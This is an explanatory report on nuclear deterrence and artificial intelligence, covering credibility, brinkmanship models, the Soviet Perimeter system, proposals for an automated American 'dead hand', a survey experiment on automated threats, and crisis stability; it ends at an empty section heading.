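# Nuclear Deterrence and Artificial Intelligence: Open Questions in Credibility, Signalling and Crisis Stability

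## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI enters it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with nuclear retaliation. Besides weapons, a state needs sensors that can detect an attack, a leader with the authority to respond, and communications that still work when the leader gives the order. Militaries have used computers for parts of this work since the 1950s and are now deciding how much of it to entrust to artificial intelligence (AI).

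### Threats, first strikes and second strikes

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Compellence means using a threat to make another state act, or undo something it has already done. Suppose state A is thinking of seizing a border province from state B. B is practising deterrence if it warns A to stay out. Once A's troops hold the province, threatening A until they leave is compellence. Most strategists consider compellence harder, since A has to back down in public.

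B can deter A by punishment, which means threatening to hurt A afterwards, or by denial, which means convincing A that the invasion would fail. Fortifications and missile defences work by denial, while nuclear weapons work mostly by punishment.

Suppose the province is worth 10 to A, and B has 50 missiles, each of which would do 20 worth of damage to A if it got through, or 1,000 if they all did. If A thinks B would retaliate with probability *p*, invading is worthwhile only when 10 is greater than *p* × 1,000, so *p* must be below 1%. The threat's credibility is *p*, how likely the target thinks B is to carry it out. With damage this large, the threat can deter even an opponent who thinks it is very probably a bluff.

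A could also attack the missiles before it takes the province. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. If A's strike destroys 45 of the 50 missiles, the remaining five can do 100 worth of damage, and A has reason to hold back only if it puts the chance of retaliation above 10%. If A also has defences that stop four of those five, the damage falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 50%. B would presumably be much readier to retaliate after a nuclear attack than after a land grab, so *p* differs between the two cases. B relies for protection on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The example suggests that this capability comes in degrees.

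If B keeps 40 of its missiles on submarines that A cannot find, then even a perfect strike on the other 10 leaves A facing 800 worth of damage. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Greitens (2026) notes in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* that belief in this logic shaped how the United States and the Soviet Union competed and communicated, including how closely they examined each new technology for its effect on the balance.

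### From sensor to launch crew

The American system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows it through an imagined Russian attack.

The first sign of a missile attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket motors. Ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight. Operators want both because sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Officers next convene a series of conferences over secure lines, linking the military command centre at the Pentagon, US Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces), the secretary of defense and the president. Participants assess the warning data in the early conferences, then confirm the launch and coordinate a response in later ones.

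The US president alone can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase containing the war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. He can choose a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. These include satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which aircraft transmit through long trailing antennas and submarines can receive without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes that they hold. No one can complete the critical steps alone, and most US weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only to an authorised code. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

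There may be very little time for all of this. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental missiles and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. Suppose, again with invented figures, that confirming the attack and convening the conference takes five minutes, and that getting the order out and the missiles away takes another five. A land-based missile with a 30-minute flight would then leave the president 20 minutes to decide, while a missile from a submarine close to the coast, with a 10-minute flight, would leave him none. One of the main hopes for AI in warning systems is that it would save some of this time. Hays argues that if software made the data clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer. Leaders might not use the saved minutes that way, however.

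Time pressure matters most to a state that plans to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. A state might plan this because its missiles in silos may not survive the attack. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can wait. The United States deliberately does not disclose whether it would launch on warning, respond after the first detonations, or wait until the attack is over. Other nuclear powers organise their chains of command differently, and in some crises leaders would have days or weeks to decide.

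Two official terms divide this chain, and writers often run them together. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates them. He is a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority: the president, through an established line of command, directing what the nuclear forces do. US doctrine gives it five functions:

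- managing the forces, which covers deployment and maintenance as well as training
- planning for their use
- monitoring the situation
- making decisions
- directing the forces to execute, or to stop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, links, facilities, procedures and people that carries that authority. A president's choice of a limited strike over a large one is part of nuclear command and control (NC2), while the satellite that warned him and the aircraft that relays his order are part of NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

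The distinction between NC3 and the exercise of authority used to interest mainly Americans. In a September 2026 speech, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan argued that the most advanced AI models have made it more important than ever because they can affect each side differently. A bad software update to a radio relay is a fault in NC3 that engineers can test for. If a language model writes the summary that a president reads before deciding, the exercise of authority has changed, even if every link works perfectly.

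### Rules, patterns and language

"AI" in this debate covers at least three kinds of software, which fail in different ways.

Fixed-rule programs follow conditions that an engineer wrote down. For example, a program might raise an alert if a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set time and moves along a ballistic path. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can trace why, but the program can fail in cases the engineer did not foresee. The United States began building SAGE, a semi-automatic air-defence network, in the early 1950s, and *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile-warning systems still rely on rules to identify launches and trajectories before human operators validate them. Rules also suit route-finding and checking codes. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such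 software because they can predict and verify what it does.

Machine learning replaces the hand-written rule with one that a program derives from examples. Engineers give the program many past sensor readings, labelled by what caused them, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them well. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, lists several uses in early warning. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also notice that a sensor's readings look more like a fault than an attack, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several past false alarms. Similar methods can predict when equipment will break down, flag intruders on a network, and search surveillance data for missile launchers or submarines. But their performance depends on how closely a new case resembles the examples they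 learned from, and nobody has sensor records of a large nuclear attack.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are also a product of machine learning, but they can do a much wider range of tasks. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text, and they can summarise, translate, answer questions and write plans or computer code. In nuclear operations, a model could condense intelligence reports, lay out response options with arguments for each, or play the opponent in an exercise. If given access to other software, it can work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with little supervision. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently and confidently as its correct ones.

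In 2025 Shanahan judged these models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, and his worry has grown. In a 2026 speech he said the most consequential risks lie outside launch authority, in AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and ends up "shaping what commanders believe to be true". A model used in an ordinary intelligence office could shape those beliefs without any connection to a nuclear network.

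### What is publicly known of current use

Public evidence shows that the United States uses AI to support nuclear operations, mainly in sensing and maintenance. There is no public evidence that it uses AI in the launch decision. The clearest working example is Pathfinder, which is used at the US-Canadian air-defence command NORAD. According to Mishra and Reiner, it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to consult separately. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, and that in 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool to connect satellite, radar and intelligence data.

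Some uses of AI in nuclear forces are far removed from crisis decisions. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for the Minuteman III missile's maintenance records, which are spread across some 60 disconnected systems. Closer to the warning chain, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* describes senior officers who expect AI to have a key role in commanding Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is planning.

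Accounts differ on how fast AI is entering nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although AI is entering the cybersecurity of NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) is more alarming. It draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, and concentrates on AI that would help predict launches and on "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, through cyberattack, sabotage or a pre-emptive strike. The article's argument relies partly on inferring capability from paperwork. But it identifies a use that discussions of launch authority miss, since a tool for finding missiles before launch could also help in a first strike.

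Russia and China disclose much less. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command and control, but it is an editorial and names no Russian or Chinese programme. A year earlier, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. The two accounts may differ partly because of the year between them, and surely differ partly because of how they define the terms. Pathfinder counts as AI in NC3 if NC3 includes every sensor network that feeds the warning system, but may not if it means only the dedicated nuclear core. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) uses the broad definition, and so finds AI already supporting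 intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting across the nuclear enterprise. Under the narrow definition, the public record supports hardly any conclusion about Russia or China. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for getting a launch order through if the leadership was dead, but this Cold War design is not evidence of modern AI. American and Chinese leaders have said that humans should control nuclear use, but that pledge does not cover supporting software.

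### The present setting

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The United States and Russia have most of the warheads. No treaty has limited their long-range forces since February 2026, when New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the lack of a successor partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to American doubts about whether the US arsenal is large enough now that China is expanding its own. China was never party to the superpower treaties, and its reasons for the build-up remain uncertain. It tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026. Perry World House doubts that arms control built for two superpowers can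 be adapted to three. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal. In May, the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of these weapons, ended without a consensus document.

### The open questions

Much of the theory of deterrence dates from the Cold War, and it left a good deal unresolved before anyone had to think about machine learning. The main questions are these:

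- Why would anyone believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out?
- When does the fear of being struck first become a reason to strike first?
- Can submarines and mobile missiles still hide from an opponent with better sensors and software to search the data?
- How certain should a leader be that a warning is real before acting on it?
- If software chooses what a leader sees and which options he considers, in what sense does he control the decision?
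- Can states still read each other's intentions when machines help to send and interpret the signals?
- What should a state conclude when it finds an intruder in its nuclear command network, and cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack?
- Once two nuclear powers are fighting, can they keep the war limited?
- How much can anyone learn about these things from history and simulations, when no two states have ever fought a nuclear war?

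## Why anyone would believe a suicidal threat

The arithmetic in the previous section took an attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation as given. It is harder to say why that estimate should be above zero. Suppose states A and B live under mutual assured destruction, and B threatens to use nuclear weapons if A crosses some line. The case against believing B has four premises:

1. If B uses nuclear weapons on A, A will very probably retaliate and destroy B.
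2. Giving up whatever lies behind the line would be less bad for B than destruction.
3. Rational leaders do not knowingly pick the worse of two outcomes.
4. A knows all of this.

So A should cross the line and expect B to protest and do nothing.

Almost everyone accepts that the argument fails if A has already launched a massive nuclear attack, because B then has little left to lose and premise 2 is false. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own country is therefore fairly easy to believe. The dispute is about anything less, such as a conventional invasion or the loss of a border province.

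The problem is worst when B threatens to answer an attack on an ally, which strategists call extended deterrence. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that a nuclear promise to an ally may be even less believable than a conventional one, because keeping it would bring heavier retaliation on the protector's own cities. One American remedy was to station troops in Western Europe, where a Soviet invasion would have killed them. The troops served as a tripwire, which *Credible commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, describes as a threat that the defender sets up and then leaves the opponent to trigger. Their deaths would have made it much harder for a president to stay out of the war, but he would still have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some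 evidence suggests that such commitments work. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found in 2014 that states that had a defence pact with a nuclear power were less often the targets of violent disputes. But a pact also brings conventional help, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the nuclear promise.

If A has no nuclear weapons, premise 1 mostly no longer holds, yet nuclear states have lost or abandoned wars against such opponents without using their nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam. Some scholars explain this by a nuclear taboo, a shared expectation that using these weapons is illegitimate and would bring terrible consequences on the user. Others think the restraint is a weaker "tradition" that leaders could abandon under pressure. Either way, the user would face sanctions, a damaged reputation and perhaps a guilty conscience, and the target can take this into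 account.

### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave a chapter to "the threat that leaves something to chance". He accepted that no sane leader would choose mutual destruction, but argued that a leader might still choose to run a risk of it.

Schelling later illustrated the idea with two mountaineers. In History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, they are roped together at the edge of a crevasse, arguing. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Another essay on the History News Network explains that probability makes it possible to divide an enormous threat that would otherwise be all or nothing. This is nuclear brinkmanship, in which states compete over how much risk each will bear.

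A small model shows how little risk it takes. Suppose the target gains a prize worth *V* if it crosses the line and nothing happens, and loses *C* if there is a war. Crossing leads to war with probability *p*, and stopping leaves the target with zero. On average, crossing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, so the target presses on only if

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

With *V* = 1 and *C* = 99, the threshold is 1%. A threatener who can create a 2% chance of war should therefore be able to stop an opponent who would not have believed a threat of certain war.

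But the threatener runs the same risk. If it also values the prize at 1 and war at 99, it shouldn't accept a 2% risk either, and both sides should stop at the same point. Brinkmanship favours a side only if that side cares more about the prize or would suffer less in a war. If the prize is worth 3 to the threatener and war would cost it 97, it can tolerate a risk of up to 3%, so it can accept a 2% risk that its opponent should not. Matthew Kroenig, who thinks nuclear superiority gives a state bargaining power, is in effect making an argument about *C*. A state that would lose only 49 in a war, because its larger arsenal could destroy more of the enemy's, has a threshold of 2% for a prize worth 1. Critics doubt that leaders see much difference between losing 49 and losing 99, since either would be a national catastrophe.

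Neither side knows the other's threshold, and the danger usually builds in steps. A 0.5% risk looks acceptable to a leader whose limit is 1%, especially if he expects the other side to back down next. After ten such steps the total risk is nearly 5%, which neither leader would have accepted at the start.

It is also unclear where the chance comes from. A climber can slip, but a nuclear weapon does not ordinarily launch itself. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott object that "barring a preexisting doomsday machine, leaders still must make a conscious choice". If so, a leader at the brink faces the original problem again. Defenders of Schelling can point to real sources of risk, such as false alarms, frightened commanders, and forces on high alert operating close to one another. But some of these could start a war even if the target does what the threatener wants, and the simple model leaves that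 out.

### Reputation, madness and delegation

A leader can also make a threat more believable by making it harder to abandon. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic penalty a leader suffers for backing down from a public threat. If that penalty is 1, equal to the value of the prize, the risk the leader will tolerate doubles from 1% to 2%. But if the line has already been crossed and the leader must choose between humiliation and certain war, the penalty would have to exceed 99 to make war the better option. Reputation can therefore support a threat to take risks much better than a threat to commit suicide. Audience costs also depend on how clearly the leader spoke. In survey experiments on the American public, Michal Smetana and colleagues found that people punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not vague ones.

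A leader could instead try to undermine premise 3 by seeming irrational, which is called the "madman strategy". But acting mad can be a shrewd move, and an opponent who suspects the act is calculated will discount it. If the leader does convince the opponent that he is mad, the opponent may doubt that a concession would satisfy him, and so have less reason to make one.

Delegation also challenges premise 3, by giving the decision to someone who might choose differently. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, these included the loss of contact with national leaders combined with signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. It may be easier to imagine a launch by an officer in a bunker, cut off from his superiors and under attack, than by a president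 weighing the future of the country. But such delegation mainly ensures that a state can retaliate once its leaders are dead. It does little to persuade anyone that the United States would start a nuclear war over Paris. To do that, the president would have to give officers the decision before any attack on his own country, and accept that one of them might act against his wishes.

### Whether nuclear threats work beyond self-defence

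If these devices worked well, nuclear states should have won many disputes by threatening to use their weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence of this in statistics and case studies. They conclude that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but not much else, because threats to use them for offensive aims are so hard to believe. Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan put troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new position, but India fought to retake the ground.

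Kroenig and others on the opposing side think that nuclear powers can coerce, particularly when they are stronger or more willing to take risks. They can cite the war in Ukraine, where Russian threats did not stop Western governments from sending arms but may have helped keep NATO from intervening directly. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite reporting that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. That estimate is far above the thresholds in the model.

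The historical record cannot settle whether nuclear threats work. Leaders choose when to make threats, and they may make them mostly when they are already in trouble, which would make nuclear threats look weaker than they are. A threat that works so well that the other side never starts a crisis will not appear in a dataset of crises. The sceptics seem right that compellence rarely succeeds, because giving way is publicly embarrassing, people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and a state that yields may be weaker in the next dispute. But nuclear threats may still affect how far an opponent is willing to go.

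### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

An automated launch system seems to remove the weak point that all these devices share, because software has no stake in surviving and will carry out a suicidal instruction if programmed to. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, and that nobody can switch off. Schelling's other well-known image is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still swerve.

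For the threat to work, the machine must fire if the opponent crosses the line, its owner must be unable to stop it, and the opponent must know both facts. It must also not fire if the opponent stays behind the line. The film's machine fails to deter because the Soviet leaders have not yet told anyone about it.

The Soviet Union did build something with a family resemblance to this machine: Perimeter, the system for launching after the leadership's death, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, gave an early account of it, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials. In his telling it works like this:

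1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station watches for two things: a break in communications with the General Staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it registers both, it forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites take off carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads.
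5. During a flight of about 30 minutes over the missile fields, they broadcast the order directly to the missiles, which can launch without their local crews.

Blair reports that the Soviet military rehearsed this in November 1984. A command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. He thought the station needed only a small team for mechanical tasks and that everything else was automatic.

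Later accounts agree on the command rockets but disagree about whether a person makes the final decision. West Hawaii Today (2012), in its account of Colonel Valery Yarynich, whose job was to perfect the system, calls it "partially automatic". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. A RAND analysis treats Perimeter as able to launch without oversight from national leaders, and lists the system falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

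The most useful evidence comes from *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), which describes Perimeter as one of several backup communication systems. The leadership would first have to send a preliminary command. A reserve command post could then issue a launch order if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the central command post. It is unknown how much freedom the reserve post's operators would have had. Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed switching on a fully automatic mode during a period of threat and telling the adversary that they had done so, which is almost exactly the Strangelove strategy. The same documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way.

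The current situation is less clear. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but that most claims about its capabilities are rumour. One unconfirmed claim is that it runs on artificial intelligence.

Keeping Perimeter secret made no sense if the Soviet Union wanted to frighten the United States. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable it, and that they built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch in a panic when an alarm comes in. On this reading, Perimeter solved a different problem from de Gaulle's. Everyone believed that the Soviet Union would retaliate for its own destruction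 if it could, and Perimeter ensured that it could. The one historical example therefore provides little evidence about whether a machine can make a threat credible when it otherwise wouldn't be, except that Soviet leaders had the chance to try it and declined.

### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States should build a system of its own. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) starts from shrinking warning times. They fear that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, will leave a president six minutes or less to respond. An enemy who thinks the United States could not respond in time might be tempted to attack.

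They consider three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive an attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack coming. Or it could place its own fast missiles near Russia and China, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. They find serious drawbacks in all three and propose automation as a fourth. Unlike Perimeter, their system would assess the incoming attack and select a response to match it.

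*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) sets out a later version that keeps the president more involved. Soon after taking office, he would review a range of attack scenarios with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and show him his earlier choice. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so. The system would then match any attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if they disagreed.

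The proposal has one real strength. A president who has never practised this decision is unlikely to make it well in a few minutes while aides rush him to a bunker, and choosing in advance might help. None of that requires automatic mode, however. The case for going further is open to several objections:

- **Detection.** Faster software does not help against a cruise missile that no sensor has picked up, and hard-to-detect weapons are a large part of the threat that Lowther and McGiffin describe.
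- **False alarms.** Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. The American system would act on incoming weapons, so a sensor error could set off a nuclear launch. Requiring different algorithms to agree reduces the risk only if they do not share the same mistake, and they would all be reading the same sensors.
- **Necessity.** If enough submarines survive any first strike, the president does not need to answer within six minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend stronger second-strike forces for this reason, which is the first of the options that Lowther and McGiffin put aside.

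Early coverage, such as *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), presented the plan as letting AI decide whether to launch. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the president would already have made the decision and the software would only apply it. This is partly fair, but in automatic mode no person would check that the attack is real or decide which scenario it resembles. Their system is also meant to deter attacks on the United States itself, where threats of retaliation are already easiest to believe.

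### The Estonia experiment

*Delegating Destruction* tests the harder case, in which a state uses an automated threat to get away with aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

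In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions include confirmation by British and American intelligence, who in the automated version confirm that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had registered their hypotheses in advance.

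They ran the experiment three times. Study 1, in September 2023, split 800 members of the public between the two versions. Its automated version said bluntly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Study 2, which about 1,060 people took in February 2024, left out that sentence and its counterpart about Putin. Study 3, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom saw both versions in random order.

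| | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, not significant | About nine points fewer in favour |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

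Automation made the public believe the threat more in both studies, but its effect on support for crossing the line was less reliable. In Study 1, 20% strongly opposed crossing it when the threat was automated, against 10.9% when Putin was in control, yet 42 to 47% still supported crossing it. With the milder wording, the difference among the public was no longer statistically significant. There was a difference among the MPs, although they did not find the automated threat any more believable. On the full seven-point scale of support and opposition, the MPs moved by only 0.18 points. The nine-point figure comes from comparing those in favour of crossing the line with everyone else.

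Schwartz and Horowitz also expected the automated threat to backfire by making Russia seem more menacing, increasing support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. In Study 1, the automated threat had no significant effect on any of these compared with the human-controlled threat. They suspect that any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

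The 2025 version of the study helps put the effect of automation in proportion by comparing the explicit threats with a vaguer warning that respondents had read first and that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that 35% of the public in Study 1 thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Making the threat explicit therefore had a considerable effect, which is evidence against the view that offensive nuclear threats are not credible enough to matter.

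The study's limits matter for the theory. Respondents answered a survey in peacetime, and few MPs would have any say in a nuclear crisis. The automated version also added a public announcement by Putin, so part of its effect could come from him staking his reputation. Most importantly, the scenario told respondents that the machine was real, so they did not have to judge that for themselves.

### When complying is dangerous too

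The rise in perceived accidents raises a puzzle. Brinkmanship needs a gap between the danger of crossing the line and the danger of staying behind it. Let *q* be the chance that the system launches by accident when the target complies. Complying now costs *qC* on average, and the target should comply only if

(*p* − *q*)*C* > (1 − *p*)*V*.

A machine that raises *p* and *q* together leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so it makes the world more dangerous without making it much safer to obey than to defy.

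This is close to what respondents in Study 1 reported, where automation raised *p* by 12.3 percentage points and *q* by a little over 13. The following calculation extends the brinkmanship model and is not part of Schwartz and Horowitz's analysis. Someone might put *p* at 50% and *q* at 30% when Putin is in control, and value defending Estonia at 40 and a nuclear attack at −100. (These starting values are invented. The attack is less bad relative to the prize than in the earlier example because Putin threatens "at least one" weapon, not total destruction.) Crossing the line and complying are both worth −30, so this person has no preference between them. Automation raises *p* to 62.3% and *q* to 43%. Crossing is now worth about −47 and complying −43, a difference of 4 in favour of backing down. If *q* had stayed at 30%, the difference would have been 17. In this example, the fear of accidents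 cancels about three-quarters of the pressure to back down that the more credible threat would otherwise have produced.

The model still predicts a small shift among the undecided, which may partly explain why more people in Study 1 wanted to back down. But Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that perceived credibility accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, leaving most of the effect unexplained.

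The most likely explanation is that people expected the danger of an accident to pass once the crisis was over. If Russia switches the machine off after NATO backs down, complying means days of exposure to accidents instead of months, and the relevant *q* is much lower than the one they reported. Fear of accidents could then help the threatener, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, but if the machine stays on to guard the conquered territory, the same fear is a reason not to give in. Respondents may also have ignored *q* when choosing, because a war they provoke feels different from one that happens to them. The averages may also be misleading, because the people who became more afraid of retaliation may not be the same people who became more afraid of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz have released their data, so other researchers could check whether the gap between a person's *p* and *q* predicts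 their choice.

None of this explains the MPs' responses, because their estimates of *p* and *q* hardly moved. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it, and so leaned towards avoiding the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The first explanation is untested because the survey asked for a single percentage, which doesn't measure how confident someone is in it. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, given the sample of 117 respondents and the weak result for the same wording in Study 2.

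### Proving that the machine is switched on

Outside an experiment, the target has to decide whether to believe that the threat is really automated. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this is a serious obstacle. Leaders dislike giving up control, so a claim to have done so is suspicious. If automated threats work, states have an incentive to bluff about them. No government will hand over the source code to prove its claim, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses.

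Even the source code would not be enough. The target would also need to know that this was the program actually running, that it was connected to real missiles, and that nobody had kept a way to turn it off. The last point is the most damaging, because the threatener does best with a machine that everyone thinks is irrevocable but that has a secret off switch. The threatener then gets the benefit of the threat and can still avoid the war. The target can work this out, so premises 2 to 4 apply again, this time to whether a rational leader would build the machine without the switch.

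A demonstration would help only a little, because it can show that the equipment works but not who would be in charge of it in a war. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the Soviet rehearsal of 1984, and according to Blair the launches looked like an ordinary test. Intercepted messages or a well-placed spy might be more convincing, because the threatener did not volunteer the information. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim would also be easier to believe from a leader who is losing a war and ready to gamble, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers.

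They add that the target does not need to be certain, and the model partly supports this. If a target thinks there is only a 5% chance that a machine sure to fire is switched on, it still faces a 5% risk of war, five times the threshold when *V* = 1 and *C* = 99. But the same arithmetic applies to an ordinary human threat. The MPs already put the chance that Putin would carry out his own threat at 38.5%. A leader whom opponents believe that much would gain little from a machine they might doubt, and would take on the risk of accidents.

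That may be the best reason to think that states will not pursue the idea, though a desperate leader might reason differently. Some states have also promised to keep humans in control. CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* mentions the joint statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made this promise for the United States and China. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not. Schwartz and Horowitz would like a binding treaty against automated launch, backed by the threat of sanctions, but concede that verifying it might be impossible. Inspectors would have to examine the same code and networks that a state would need to reveal to prove that its doomsday machine was real.

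## Crisis stability and the fear of being struck first

The threats described in the previous section work by making an opponent afraid of war. But a state that fears a nuclear attack can attack first. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain enough from striking first in a crisis to be tempted to do so.

Two states can deter each other without having crisis stability. Suppose each has 100 missiles in the open, and either could destroy 95 of the other's in a surprise attack. On an ordinary day neither attacks, because it has nothing to gain and the five surviving missiles could destroy five of the attacker's cities. In a crisis, each may come to think that it will lose five cities if it strikes first and a hundred if it waits. If both states move their missiles to submarines that nobody can find, neither gains by going first, however frightened it is. Yet one of them might then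 feel safe enough to invade a neighbour, so crisis stability doesn't guarantee deterrence of smaller attacks.

Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons. A treaty could provide it by freezing two states at 100 exposed missiles each, with inspectors to prevent cheating, but both states would be just as tempted to strike first in a crisis. The superpowers came closer to having crisis stability without arms-race stability. Both had missile submarines by 1972, when they signed treaties limiting missile defences and long-range weapons. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes how they then began a more expensive competition in accuracy, stealth and speed.

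### The dispute over strategic stability

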